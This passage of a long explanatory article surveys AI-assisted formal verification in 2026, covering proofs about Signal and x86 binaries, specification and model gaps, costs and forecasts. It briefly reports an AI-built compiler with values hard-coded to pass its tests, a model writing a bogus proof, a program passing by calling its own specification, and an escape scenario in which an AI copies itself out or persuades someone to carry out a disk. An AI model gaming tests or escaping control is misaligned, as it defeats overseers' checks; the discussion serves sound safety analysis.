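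EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the verified binary is a small program that links to libsignal, sets up conversations between two people and exchanges messages. It is not the Signal app itself. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the Android and iOS apps, key generation and side channels among the things left out, and reports that the work found no new flaws in the parts it covered.

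Leaving out key generation is a serious gap. If a phone picked its secret keys predictably, an attacker could guess them, and none of the proved properties would help. A side channel is an indirect leak, such as a calculation taking slightly longer for some keys than for others. To rule out a timing leak, a proof has to compare two runs with different keys and show that they take the same time. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, by Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues, presents a method for this kind of comparison, so future proofs about Signal could perhaps include one.

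Nasrabadi's doctoral thesis (2025) had already presented CryptoBap, a framework for verifying cryptographic protocols in machine code for ARM and RISC-V processors. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their work as the first to connect the security of the protocol to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

### An ordinary PC processor

On October 30 the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof about a program that is linked with glibc and runs on 64-bit x86 processors. Leip believes it is the first published proof to cover a whole run of such a program, from when Linux starts it until it exits.

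Even a simple program is complicated in this setting. Before it reaches `main`, where the programmer's own code begins, glibc runs about ten times as many different instructions as musl does on RISC-V. It also chooses versions of common functions to suit the processor. One of them is `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text:

| | musl on RISC-V | glibc on the x86 processor used |
|---|---|---|
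| Instructions | 14 | 316 |
| Jumps | 4 | 45 |
| Return instructions | 1 | 12 |

The longer version is faster because it compares many bytes at once. The proof had to cover that version because glibc calls `strcmp` while starting up.

Under the theorem, every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way. The program may still crash or get stuck during start-up, but the theorem limits what it may do in that case, such as what it may print. The theorem assumes a specific processor model, and that Linux never refuses a request for memory and nothing outside the program interferes with it. These conditions are narrow, and the program, like the RISC-V ones, has a single thread and loads no shared libraries. But many servers run x86 and glibc, so a framework that handles them is useful even if its first theorem is modest.

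Zellic and V12 began in mid-September and had experts guide the AI models throughout. In about six weeks they built the processor model, a vocabulary for stating theorems, the tools for proving them and the first proofs.

### Aristotle on C code and hardware

Harmonic announced in late October that it was using its prover Aristotle to verify software and hardware. In one example Fonseca describes, Aristotle fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original.

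Large-number arithmetic suits proof well because its bugs can be extremely rare. A computer stores a very large number as a list of smaller ones, often with 64 bits each, and adds two large numbers piece by piece, carrying a 1 when necessary. With two decimal digits per piece, the sum 1999 + 1 works like this:

```
99 + 01     = 100    write 00, carry 1
19 + 00 + 1 = 20     write 20
result        2000
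```

A faster version might add several pieces at once and deal with the carries afterwards. If it loses a carry that has to pass straight through a piece, random tests would almost certainly miss the bug. With 64-bit pieces, such a carry occurs only if the two pieces being added sum to exactly 2⁶⁴ − 1, which has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance for random numbers. An equivalence proof has to cover those numbers as well.

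The original program is the specification here, as `rev` could be for Lean's faster list reversal, so the faster version reproduces any mistake in the original.

Verifying hardware is similar to verifying a loop. A chip's registers change with each tick of its clock, so an engineer looks for a property that holds when the chip is switched on and stays true after every tick. Mistakes are expensive because a manufacturer usually can't change a circuit once it has made the chip, so companies such as AMD and Intel used proof assistants long before AI could write the proofs.

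Several smaller projects have similar aims. Fonseca mentions that Theorem and Anthropic proved isolation properties of a sandbox built on xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The start-up SF-Tensor is using Lean to model the low-level language of Nvidia's graphics chips. The company AutoResearch announced that it had verified seven tools for WebAssembly, a code format that web browsers run, on x86 and RISC-V.

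### The four projects compared

| Project | Property proved | Trusted base, besides the proof assistant | Human labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 harnesses never crash on inputs under 64 MB | Harnesses, models of RISC-V and Linux | A few weeks, with no handwritten specifications |
| AlphaProof Code | Four security properties of Signal's one-to-one messaging | About 26,000 lines, with key generation left out | Four weeks, with people guiding the specifications |
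| Zellic and V12 | Every run of a program that reaches `main` ends as specified | Models of x86 and Linux, one specific processor | About six weeks, with experts guiding the AI |
| Harmonic | Faster C code gives the same results as the original | The original code, a model of how C behaves | – |

Anthropic and Theorem were able to cover by far the most software because "never crashes" means the same thing for every library. Security properties differ between protocols, so the Signal team had to write its own, but it learned much more about one program. A team with a limited budget might sensibly prove only that most of its code never crashes, and write specifications by hand for the parts where a silent failure would do the most harm.

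The weeks in the table are calendar time for whole teams and may leave out earlier work on tools and models, so they can't be compared directly with seL4's 20 person-years. But the kind of work people do has clearly changed. Most of the effort on seL4 went into finding invariants and writing proofs. In these projects, agents did almost all of that, while people built the models and decided what to prove.

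The models deserve special care because many proofs depend on them. A mistake in Theorem's model of RISC-V could undermine all 239 theorems, while a mistake in one harness would affect only one. Rocq and Lean can't detect a mistake in the model, since they take it as given. Engineers can look for one by running the same instructions on the model and a real processor and comparing the results. This still relies on testing, but a team has to test only one model, and every later proof that uses it benefits.

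## Specifications and assumptions, where verified software can still fail

A proof about software shows that a mathematical model of the program satisfies a specification. This doesn't guarantee that the program will do what people intended when it runs on a real computer. The specification may differ from what they intended (the specification gap), and the model may differ from the real machine (the model gap). A better prover closes neither gap, because it takes the specification and the model as given.

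### A sorting program that returns nothing

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, illustrate the specification gap with sorting. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order:

```
for all positions i < j in the output:   output[i] ≤ output[j]
```

A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no elements out of order. The obvious repairs help only partly. For the input [3, 1, 3], the right answer is [1, 3, 3]:

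| The output must | Wrong output still allowed |
|---|---|
| Be in order | [ ] |
| Be in order and have the input's length | [0, 0, 0] |
| Also contain the same values as the input | [1, 1, 3] |
| Be in order and contain each value as often as the input does | None |

The last version says that the output rearranges the input, which was the missing requirement.

A specification can also be too strong. If it required each element to be strictly larger than the one before, no program could meet it for [3, 1, 3], and somebody would notice when the proof failed. A precondition that is too strong is harder to notice. If the specification assumed that the input has no repeated values, the proof would succeed, but the theorem wouldn't cover [3, 1, 3].

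Tools like *claimcheck* can look for such mistakes, but *Intent Formalization* (2026) points out that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct. Fedorin (2026) adds in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that the answer usually depends on the world outside the program, so a better programming language can't provide it.

### A midpoint that turns negative

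Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range between two positions, `low` and `high`. The program calculates the midpoint as (low + high)/2. For whole numbers of unlimited size, it is easy to prove that the midpoint lies between `low` and `high`. But a signed 32-bit number can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and on typical hardware a larger sum wraps around to a negative number:

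```
                     unlimited integers    signed 32-bit
low                      1,500,000,000     1,500,000,000
high                     2,000,000,000     2,000,000,000
low + high               3,500,000,000      −794,967,296
(low + high) / 2         1,750,000,000      −397,483,648
```

The program would then try to read a position before the start of the list. The theorem is still true, but it describes arithmetic that the machine doesn't do. Tests would probably miss the bug too, since it appears only in lists with more than a billion elements. If the proof had used a model of 32-bit integers, it would have failed, and the programmer could have switched to `low + (high − low)/2`, which never exceeds `high`. The overflow that kirancodes found in Lean's runtime was the same kind of mistake.

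The gap between a program and its model is wider when an AI system reads the program and writes the model. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), an article from the company Runtime Verification, describes a test in which Claude had to model Etcd, a database that runs on several computers. Etcd keeps its copies of the data consistent with a published method called Raft. Claude returned essentially the model from the Raft paper's appendix. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across the leading AI systems tested, the generated models scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code.

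It is safer to have a fixed program do the translation. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) uses tools such as Aeneas and Hax to turn cryptographic Rust code into Lean. Fixing a mistake in such a tool prevents it in every later translation. But the tool becomes part of the trusted base, and *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies three classes of difference between Rust programs and the models Hax makes of them for another proof assistant, F*. Running the program and its model on the same random inputs can catch some of these differences.

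Software can still fail after a model of its design has been proved correct, if the code doesn't match the model. In July 2025 Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, spent four person-weeks proving in Rocq that, under Monad's design, any transaction the network accepts can pay its fee when it runs. Programmers then wrote the fee check in C++, but it didn't allow for a recent change to how the code reads account balances, which colleagues had made so that more transactions could run in parallel. A computer on the test network crashed when a transaction couldn't pay its fee. The team fixed the bug long before Monad's launch, and later proved that the C++ function matches the model.

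### Where the bugs in verified systems were

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. None was in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although the team spent more than eight months looking there.

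Eleven bugs were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi, for example, deleted its old copy of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps could lose data. Another of the eleven came from a function that Verdi's tools generated from verified code. The function called itself once for each entry that a lagging computer had missed. The proof didn't cover memory use, and after about 500,000 missed requests the function ran out of memory.

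Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet discards duplicate requests, so an "add 1" that the network delivers twice is applied only once, but its specification didn't require this. Its developers knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug. The second bug was in one of Chapar's example programs, which contained a check that could never fail.

The remaining three were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message, but the verifier reported a prover crash only in a later one. So if the prover crashed, the build tool reported every program as verified, even one containing a false assertion.

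Researchers found a similar pattern of bugs in the C compiler CompCert when they tested it with Csmith, which generates random C programs and compares how different compilers handle them. By Fonseca and colleagues' count, Csmith found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 in CompCert. Six of the CompCert bugs made it produce wrong code, and all six were in its unverified front end. One made CompCert treat −1 as a huge positive number, and therefore as larger than 1.

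Two more bugs arose because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor omitted the size limit on part of an instruction. The compiler produced an instruction containing −44,432, which doesn't fit in the 16 bits available. The assembler rejected it, so no faulty program resulted. A comment under Regehr's *Trust, But Verify* mentions later cases in which the compiler stopped with an internal error. But after about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no optimisation bugs in CompCert, though it found them in every other compiler it tested.

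Cryptographic libraries have a longer record of use. Firefox and Linux include code from HACL\*, a library with 245,000 lines of verified F\* code. Bhargavan (2026) reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that the library's developers twice found bugs in the specifications in nine years. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the library to different platforms.

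Bhargavan also wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, a newer library from his company Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi 2026, revised in June) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused real decryption failures in Signal's protocol. The other four, including a wrong constant and a missing step in a calculation, were in verified specification and proof code.

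Fonseca and colleagues explain that verified code itself rarely fails because a bug survives only if the programmer makes a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it, whereas in unverified code the programmer's mistake is enough. They also examined four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs reported in a single year. Those systems are larger and have far more users than the verified ones, so the totals aren't comparable, but the bugs are evidence that protocols are hard to get right without proofs.

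### How to test a specification

The simplest test is to run a specification on examples. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, use four kinds of example. They illustrate them with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list and returns −1 if the number isn't there. Positions count from 0, and the list is [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] unless the table gives another:

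| Example | Correct verdict | Faulty specification that gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The list itself | Accept as input | Requires every number to be larger than the last |
| The list [3, 2, 3] | Reject as input | Checks only the list's length |
| Output −1 when looking for 24 | Accept | Allows only positions in the list |
| Output 3 when looking for 20 | Reject | Allows any position that holds 20 |

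Examples that a specification should reject are harder to collect, because they have to be wrong in plausible ways. Agarwal and colleagues took many from Codeforces, a programming contest site where competitors try to break each other's programs. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications that accepted everything they should for 77% of the problems, but this fell to 58% when the specifications also had to reject everything they should.

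Another method is to mutate the program, making small changes that alter its behaviour, and see whether it still verifies. *KBSpec* (2026) scores a specification by the share of faulty variants that fail verification. This score can be too high, since a variant may fail only because the old proof no longer fits the changed code. Variants that still verify point to behaviour that the specification doesn't cover. Fonseca and colleagues exposed the omission in IronFleet this way, when they changed seven lines so that the server no longer discarded duplicates and the program still verified.

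Engineers can also restore real bugs, as the team that verified Signal's library did with two old ones. Category Labs used its fee bug to test Claude Opus 4.8. Claude repeatedly failed to find it in the C++ code and the design document. When given the formal specification and asked to sketch a proof, Claude missed the bug again and wrote a bogus proof. When asked for a counterexample in the same conversation, it found the bug. Category Labs says agents often spend days trying to prove a false statement but find a counterexample immediately when asked for one, so it makes sense to ask for a counterexample first.

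A team can also have two writers specify the program independently, then use a solver to prove the two versions equivalent. This helps only if the writers don't make the same mistake. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, asked a model 30 times to specify a program that finds the last place where a list goes down, or returns −1 if it never does. Five of the specifications were correct, but eight shared an error that always allowed −1 as an answer, so a vote would have chosen the faulty version.

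One remedy is to have the model write the specification in two artificial languages, designed so that it can't use the same structure in both. The method accepts a specification only if a solver proves that the two versions agree. Accepted specifications that allowed all the tested correct outputs rejected 98.6% of buggy programs on one benchmark and 96.2% on a harder one, compared with 92.8% and 78.3% for the best alternative method.

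Agreement between a program and its specification means little if the two weren't produced independently. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had one model turn the entry criteria for clinical trials into a specification and another turn them into a program. When both worked from the same list of extracted facts, the program met the specification in 50 of 52 cases, because the list left almost nothing to disagree about. When each read the original text, two copies of GPT-4.1-mini agreed only 59.3% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model and the two copies had different instructions, so better models with matching instructions might agree more often. In another pairing, one program passed by calling the specification it was supposed to meet.

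Finally, engineers can try to prove facts that should follow from the specification. Nobody can prove from the weak sorting specification that sorting [2, 1] gives [1, 2], and the failed attempt would show what is missing. Proving that the specification allows something absurd also helps. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with one for a simple counter and proved that a single operation could leave the counter at any value, because IronFleet's specification allowed the server to repeat the operation.

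### How well models write and judge specifications

Models write correct programs more reliably than correct specifications. In May 2026, Agarwal and colleagues asked models to write specifications for 581 contest problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems that it had specified wrongly.

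*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined results that the Rust verifier Verus had already accepted. It checked whether each specification was nontrivial, whether it gave the right verdicts on examples, and whether Verus could prove it equivalent to a reference specification. Only 42.3% passed all three checks. One faulty specification was for a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. It required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection, so for [1, 2] and [3] it allowed [9].

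The true share of good specifications is probably higher than 42.3%, because Verus may fail to prove two equivalent specifications equivalent. The reference specifications can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of the 762 as suspicious, and reviewers found probable defects in 36 of those. When the team repaired one, 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed against the original turned out to be equivalent to the repaired version.

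Difficulty with proofs can distort these scores even more. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested models from 2025 on 164 small problems in Rocq. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 28%. But a specification passed only if a model could prove that the specification accepts a long list of correct examples, and even for specifications written by experts, this proof succeeded only 30% of the time. The 28% is therefore a poor measure of how well the model writes specifications.

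Faulty code can mislead a model that reads it before writing a specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models on faulty programs, and only about a quarter of the programs received a valid specification that matched the requirement. When a specification let a faulty program pass, the reason was more often that the program had misled the model than that the specification was simply too weak. A model should therefore write the specification from the requirement, without seeing the code if possible.

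Models also miss errors when they check specifications. GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of 191 faulty specifications that it had written. Amster and colleagues think that a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to see sorting in the specification. Their tool therefore has one model translate the specification into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compare the translation with the requirement. In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array, but the translation described a program that removes the last element, which made the mistake obvious.

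The team scored each judge by averaging the share of good specifications it approved and the share of bad ones it rejected, so guessing would score about 50%. A single model that saw both texts scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, depending on the formal language. The tool raised this to between 87.9% and 93.1%, partly because its judge also had a list of common mistakes and harmless differences. The benefit shrank with stronger judges and was almost gone for the strongest, at least in a version of the tool that also showed the judge the specification.

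### What "formally verified" leaves out

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they have proved, and about what. Keles points out that a bug report is easy to check, but a proof covers every input, and a mistake in the definitions, the model or the prover can undermine all of it. Readers used to assume that CompCert's and seL4's theorems were worth proving because experts had staked their reputations on them, reviewers had examined them and other people had built on them. AI produces proofs far faster than people can examine them this way.

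Tolmach and Klaus make a similar point about a software development kit that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude formalise. The work led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but argue that formalising code this way doesn't show that the rest of it is correct unless somebody reviews the model and the specification. Even for a queue shared by several threads, somebody has to decide whether to prove that items leave in order, that no thread can block all the others, or that the program never misuses memory.

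The main reply is that some valuable properties, such as never crashing or never misusing memory, need very little specification because they mean the same thing for every program. Bhargavan says that most bugs in cryptographic libraries are memory errors, wrong results or indirect leaks of secrets. A proof can rule out all memory errors in the code it covers, so reviewers can concentrate on everything else. Fuzzing lean-zip found no memory errors in the verified code, which supports this.

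This is a good argument for proving narrow properties, but not for giving the software a broad label. The sorting program that returns an empty list never crashes, but it doesn't sort correctly. The recent proofs that libraries don't crash cover only certain uses of them, on a model of the processor. Keles, who is optimistic about formal verification, doubts that anyone could define correctness for something like a user interface, where much depends on taste.

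In practice the two sides are close. Keles praises Anthropic and Google DeepMind for stating the limits of their proofs, and Bhargavan's company has begun rewriting its documentation to state more precisely what it has proved. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* finds the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library as in libcrux, but also finds differences in how well the projects document the limits of their proofs and how consistently they rerun them. It is clumsier to write "These 239 test programs never crash on inputs under 64 MB, if our models of RISC-V and Linux are right" than "formally verified", but readers can see from the longer claim that the libraries might still return wrong answers.

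## Costs, forecasts and the case for verifying software widely

Even a narrow proof is worth paying for only if it costs less than the bugs it prevents. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) wrote that engineers had verified so little software because, for most systems, the bugs cost less on average than the proofs that would remove them. He added that users usually bear the cost of bugs, while developers would have to pay for the proofs.

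Suppose a library has a 1% chance each year of a flaw that does $10 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000 a year, so a $4 million proof would take 40 years to pay for itself, and a $2,000 proof about a week. But if the developer bears only 1% of the damage, its expected loss is $1,000 a year, and the $2,000 proof would take two years to pay off. Cheaper proofs make far more software affordable to verify, but somebody other than the developer may still have to pay.

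### What one proof costs

If an expert costs $200,000 a year, including overheads, the 20 person-years that went into seL4's proof come to $4 million. Anthropic and Theorem's no-crash proofs reportedly took over 100 million tokens per binary. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, gives that model's prices as $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million tokens of output. Rereading text from a cache costs only $0.20 per million. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, according to Willison. For exactly 100 million tokens, the bill would be:

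| How the tokens divide | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All output | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| All new input | $400 | $800 |
| 90% reread from a cache, 5% new input, 5% output | $138 | – |

An agent rereads the same files at almost every step. If the reported total includes this rereading, the bottom row is probably the most realistic. If it counts only the text Claude wrote, the top row probably is.

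An expert costs about $900 a working day, so even $4,000 pays for less than a week of their time. Kleppmann calculates that seL4's proof took half a person-day per line of C, and at that rate the expert would verify about nine lines. The comparison overstates Claude's advantage, though, because Claude proved only that programs don't crash, while the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does only what its specification allows.

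Prices are also falling. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the new model's running cost at 40% below that of Opus 5 on typical workloads. List prices for input and output fell by 20%, so the rest of the saving has to come mostly from using fewer tokens:

```
new cost / old cost  =  (new price / old price) × (new tokens / old tokens)
0.60                 =  0.80 × 0.75
```

That is about a quarter fewer tokens. The true drop may be smaller, because the price of cache reads fell by 60%. Proofs may also differ from typical workloads, but if the same ratio held, a proof that cost $2,500 with Opus 5 (100 million output tokens) would cost $1,500 with Opus 5.5 (75 million).

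The labour needed for mathematical proofs has fallen much faster. De Moura gives the example of the Prime Number Theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers get larger. One mathematician working with an AI agent formalised it in 25,000 lines of Lean in three weeks. An earlier formalisation took dozens of contributors more than a year.

The token bill leaves out failed attempts, the computers that check the proofs, the work of building a model of the processor, and human review. Review can easily cost more than the tokens. The proofs about Signal's library depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Reading them once at 200 lines an hour, which is fast for a specification, would take 130 hours and cost over $14,000 at $900 a day.

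### Repairing proofs when the code changes

Most software changes all the time, and a proof covers only the version somebody proved. Even a harmless change can break it. The Dafny program that added up the numbers from 1 to *n* counted upwards, and its loop invariant was s = i(i+1)/2. Suppose a programmer rewrites the loop to start at *n* and count down, adding *i* to *s* on each pass and then lowering *i* by 1. The result is the same, but the old invariant is now false. The new proof needs this one:

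```
s = n(n+1)/2 − i(i+1)/2
```

At the start *i* is *n* and *s* is 0, so the invariant holds. At the end *i* is 0, which gives s = n(n+1)/2, as before. The specification hasn't changed, so nobody has to review it again, and an agent on its own can look for the new invariant.

Proof repair is harder if the program's purpose changes as well, because somebody has to decide what the new version should do and revise the specification. For seL4, one new feature that touched less than 5% of the code took about a person-year of proof repair.

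Some proofs break even when the program and its meaning stay the same. After an update, an automatic solver may no longer find a proof it found before. Proofs about machine code can also break when a new compiler version puts values in different registers and moves every address.

A prover that can write a proof from scratch can also replace a broken one, so the cost of a new proof is a rough upper limit on the cost of repair. For a library with 12 releases a year, $2,000 per release is $24,000 a year, a small expense for a large company. But a project that merges 100 changes a day would pay $200,000 a day if it proved every version from scratch. Such projects need proofs built in pieces, so that changing one function leaves most of the pieces unchanged.

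AI makes proof repair more pressing because it also speeds up changes to the code. Anthropic reports that one tester of Opus 5.5 completed a 680,000-line code migration in less than a day, a job that would have taken a team of engineers weeks. A team that can replace that much code in a day needs to repair its proofs nearly as fast, or it will soon be running unverified code.

### Four forecasts

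Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, expected theorem provers to reach PhD level by 2026. He made this forecast in a comment on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a critique of the idea that proof could make AI safe. The forecast was right and, if anything, too cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol proved 90 of the 100 doctoral-level problems in FATE-X, and by November AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. These results don't show whether his hopes for what such provers would do for safety were justified.

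On December 8, 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He gave three reasons: proofs were about to become vastly cheaper, people would want them for AI-written code they had no time to review, and a proof checker would reject any invalid proof a model produced. He thought the process still needed a specialist's guidance but could become fully automatic within a few years.

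Proofs have become cheaper, and Claude needed no handwritten specifications for the 123 libraries. By November 2026 Keles thought it hard to deny that formal verification had gone mainstream. He pointed to a rush of new companies and to discussion of the subject among people leading work on popular coding tools. Fonseca says one such company, &Truth, plans to use Lean to prove AI-written software correct. This is good evidence of interest, but it doesn't show that ordinary programmers now ship proofs with their code. Kleppmann suspected that culture would soon be a bigger obstacle than technology.

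He was too confident about the checkers. He described a proof checker as a small program that is itself verified, so that an invalid proof could hardly get past it. Lean's official kernel wasn't verified, and the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past it in July. Lean now has better protection. De Moura told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that there were two verified checkers, with a third coming soon.

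In February 2026, de Moura forecast that people would rebuild the most important software layer by layer, with proofs included. He would start with cryptography, basic libraries, databases, programs that read common file formats, and compilers. Engineers would first use Lean to verify existing code and later write the replacements in Lean.

De Moura's example of the danger was a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic had built with parallel agents in two weeks for under $20,000. It could compile Linux, but it contained values hard-coded to pass its tests. He wrote that AI could not yet prove such a compiler correct. Later in the year, agents ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks, but they had an existing proof to follow, so this doesn't settle whether they could have verified Anthropic's compiler.

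The big projects of the autumn belong to his first stage, and the largest used Rocq instead of Lean. They also suggest that the second stage may be less necessary than he thought. If agents can prove properties of the machine code that people already run, engineers have less reason to rewrite it. A rewrite would still help with properties that are hard to prove once the code is written. De Moura wants a version of the database SQLite with a proof that a crash during a write can't corrupt the data and that a reader never sees someone else's half-finished change. The autumn's no-crash theorems cover one thread at a time, so they couldn't establish the second property.

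He also argues that verified components fit together safely, because each comes with a proof that it meets a shared specification. This holds if the specifications match and cover everything that passes between the components. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems were in the connecting code.

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made the boldest forecast, predicting verified compilers, a verified Linux kernel and verified major chips by 2027. Verified compilers are the closest of these goals because the C compiler CompCert has had a correctness proof since 2009, but most C programs are still compiled with GCC or Clang.

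Verifying the Linux kernel is much further away. It has about 40 million lines, and verifying them at seL4's rate would take about 92,000 person-years. AI can do most of that work, but a kernel handles many tasks at once on several processors, and the recent proofs about binaries avoid this difficulty. Verifying whole chips is also a long way off, although manufacturers have verified parts of them. Leip says the x86 instruction set is notably harder to model than RISC-V, and the x86 proof published in October takes the processor's behaviour as given.

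This forecast is hard to judge without knowing what "verified" means. A proof that Linux never misuses memory would be a great achievement, but far easier than a proof that Linux does everything its users rely on. The first might arrive surprisingly soon, but the second looks very unlikely by the end of 2027, if only because nobody has written the specification.

### When attackers find bugs faster than people can patch them

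Security is the strongest reason to verify software soon. Anthropic argues that AI can now easily find and exploit the many bugs in most software, and that the standard defences are no longer enough. Defenders can use the same AI to find bugs, but because an attacker needs only one, they have to fix nearly all of them.

Suppose a program has 100 exploitable bugs and its developers find and fix 95. If attackers have an even chance of finding each of the other five, the chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If the developers fix 99, the chance is still 50%. A proof that the program has no bugs of this kind would reduce the chance to zero, as long as the theorem covers the ways attackers can reach the code.

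A patch also has to reach the people who need it. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* lists reasons many industries are slow to install patches. Regulations govern software updates for medical devices, some equipment has to keep working with other companies' products, and some operators can't tolerate the downtime. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the patch fixed, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

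Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* concludes that proof could replace this race. Galois is a verification company, so it would benefit if people agreed. The paper's evidence that AI can do the work is mostly mathematical, including several solved Erdős problems. The proofs about the 123 libraries and Signal are more direct evidence because they concern real software.

Verified software still faces slow updates, however. A hospital that can't install a patch this month can't install a verified replacement either. Once installed, verified code should need fewer urgent patches. Attackers can use provers too. A failed proof attempt on open-source code can lead an attacker to the same bug it would lead the developer to, and the attacker can exploit the bug without waiting for users to install anything.

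Proof probably favours attackers a little at first and defenders later, if defenders adopt what they prove. Attackers will also move to whatever the proofs leave out, such as key generation in Signal or people who can be tricked into giving away a password. Proofs still help, because they leave defenders a smaller area to watch.

For its lower-risk option, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying widely used programs with fewer than 200,000 lines and having a concrete plan for getting people to use the verified versions. This seems a sensible place to start. For software as large as the Linux kernel, which is about 200 times that size, the article recommends looking at other defences as well.

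### Making AI systems safe by proof

Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark have a more ambitious use for cheap proofs. They want powerful AI systems to be built only in forms that provably meet requirements set by humans. David Dalrymple and colleagues developed a related framework called "guaranteed safe AI". It needs a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI will meet the specification.

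A water tank makes a simple example. An AI decides how much water to add each minute, and the tank must never hold more than 100 litres. If *x* is the current level, *u* the water added and *d* the water people use, the world model is

```
next level = x + u − d        with d ≥ 0
```

A small guard program blocks any action for which x + u is more than 100. The proof that the level never exceeds 100 is by induction. The level starts at or below 100, and the next level is x + u − d, which can't exceed x + u and so can't exceed 100. The AI can be any neural network, however badly it behaves, because the proof concerns only the guard and the tank.

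But if rain falls into the tank, the level can rise without anyone adding water. The tank can then overflow even though the theorem is still true of the model.

The main objection to the programme is that nobody knows how to write the model or the specification for an AI that answers questions about biology. Somebody can add rain to the model of a tank, but this model would have to predict what people will do with the answers and what would then happen in their bodies. The specification would have to define harm precisely enough for a proof. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* compares the framework with the models that structural engineers use to estimate forces and tolerances in bridges. It notes that the proponents of guaranteed safe AI hope for much stronger guarantees than those models give.

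The progress of 2026 made the verifier far better, but it doesn't answer this objection, because a verifier takes the world model and the specification as given. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) said that the methods of the time couldn't give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave, although it expressed hope that further research would help.

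Omohundro replies that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be proved, instead of trying to prove an existing system safe. An engineer needs only one program that comes with a proof, not a method that works for every program, so the halting problem, which critics of verification often bring up, doesn't rule this out. Omohundro agrees that replacing today's technology with provably safe systems would be very hard, and that the transition might involve great hardship and loss of life. But he thinks more powerful adversaries will make the transition necessary and better AI will make it possible.

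This reply works well when a simple barrier can prevent the harm. Suppose a company wants to stop an AI from copying itself out of a data centre, and the AI's parameters take up a terabyte. If the only connection to the outside world provably carries at most 10 megabytes a day, a complete copy would take about 274 years. The proof needs a model of the connection but no theory of the AI's goals. But 10 megabytes is about ten novels' worth of text, so the AI could still persuade somebody to carry out a disk. A limit low enough to rule that out would make the AI useless for most purposes.

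Some current work has more modest aims. The British research agency ARIA set out its hopes for the field in *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (2024), and a 2026 call from its Safeguarded AI programme funds machine-checked proofs about security-critical software. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one of the funded projects, Keystone, which involves Imperial College London and EPFL. Keystone deals with the software that takes users' questions, runs a language model on them and returns the answers. Several customers' questions may share one graphics chip, so a fault could expose one customer's data to another, and an attacker who shut down the service would cut off everyone who depends on it.

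*AI Security Priorities* (2026) also recommends this kind of work, partly because people can't fully monitor what AI agents do. The objection about world models is much weaker here, because "One customer never receives another's data" is a statement about a computer that engineers can write down precisely. They could prove it without knowing whether the answers customers receive are safe to follow.
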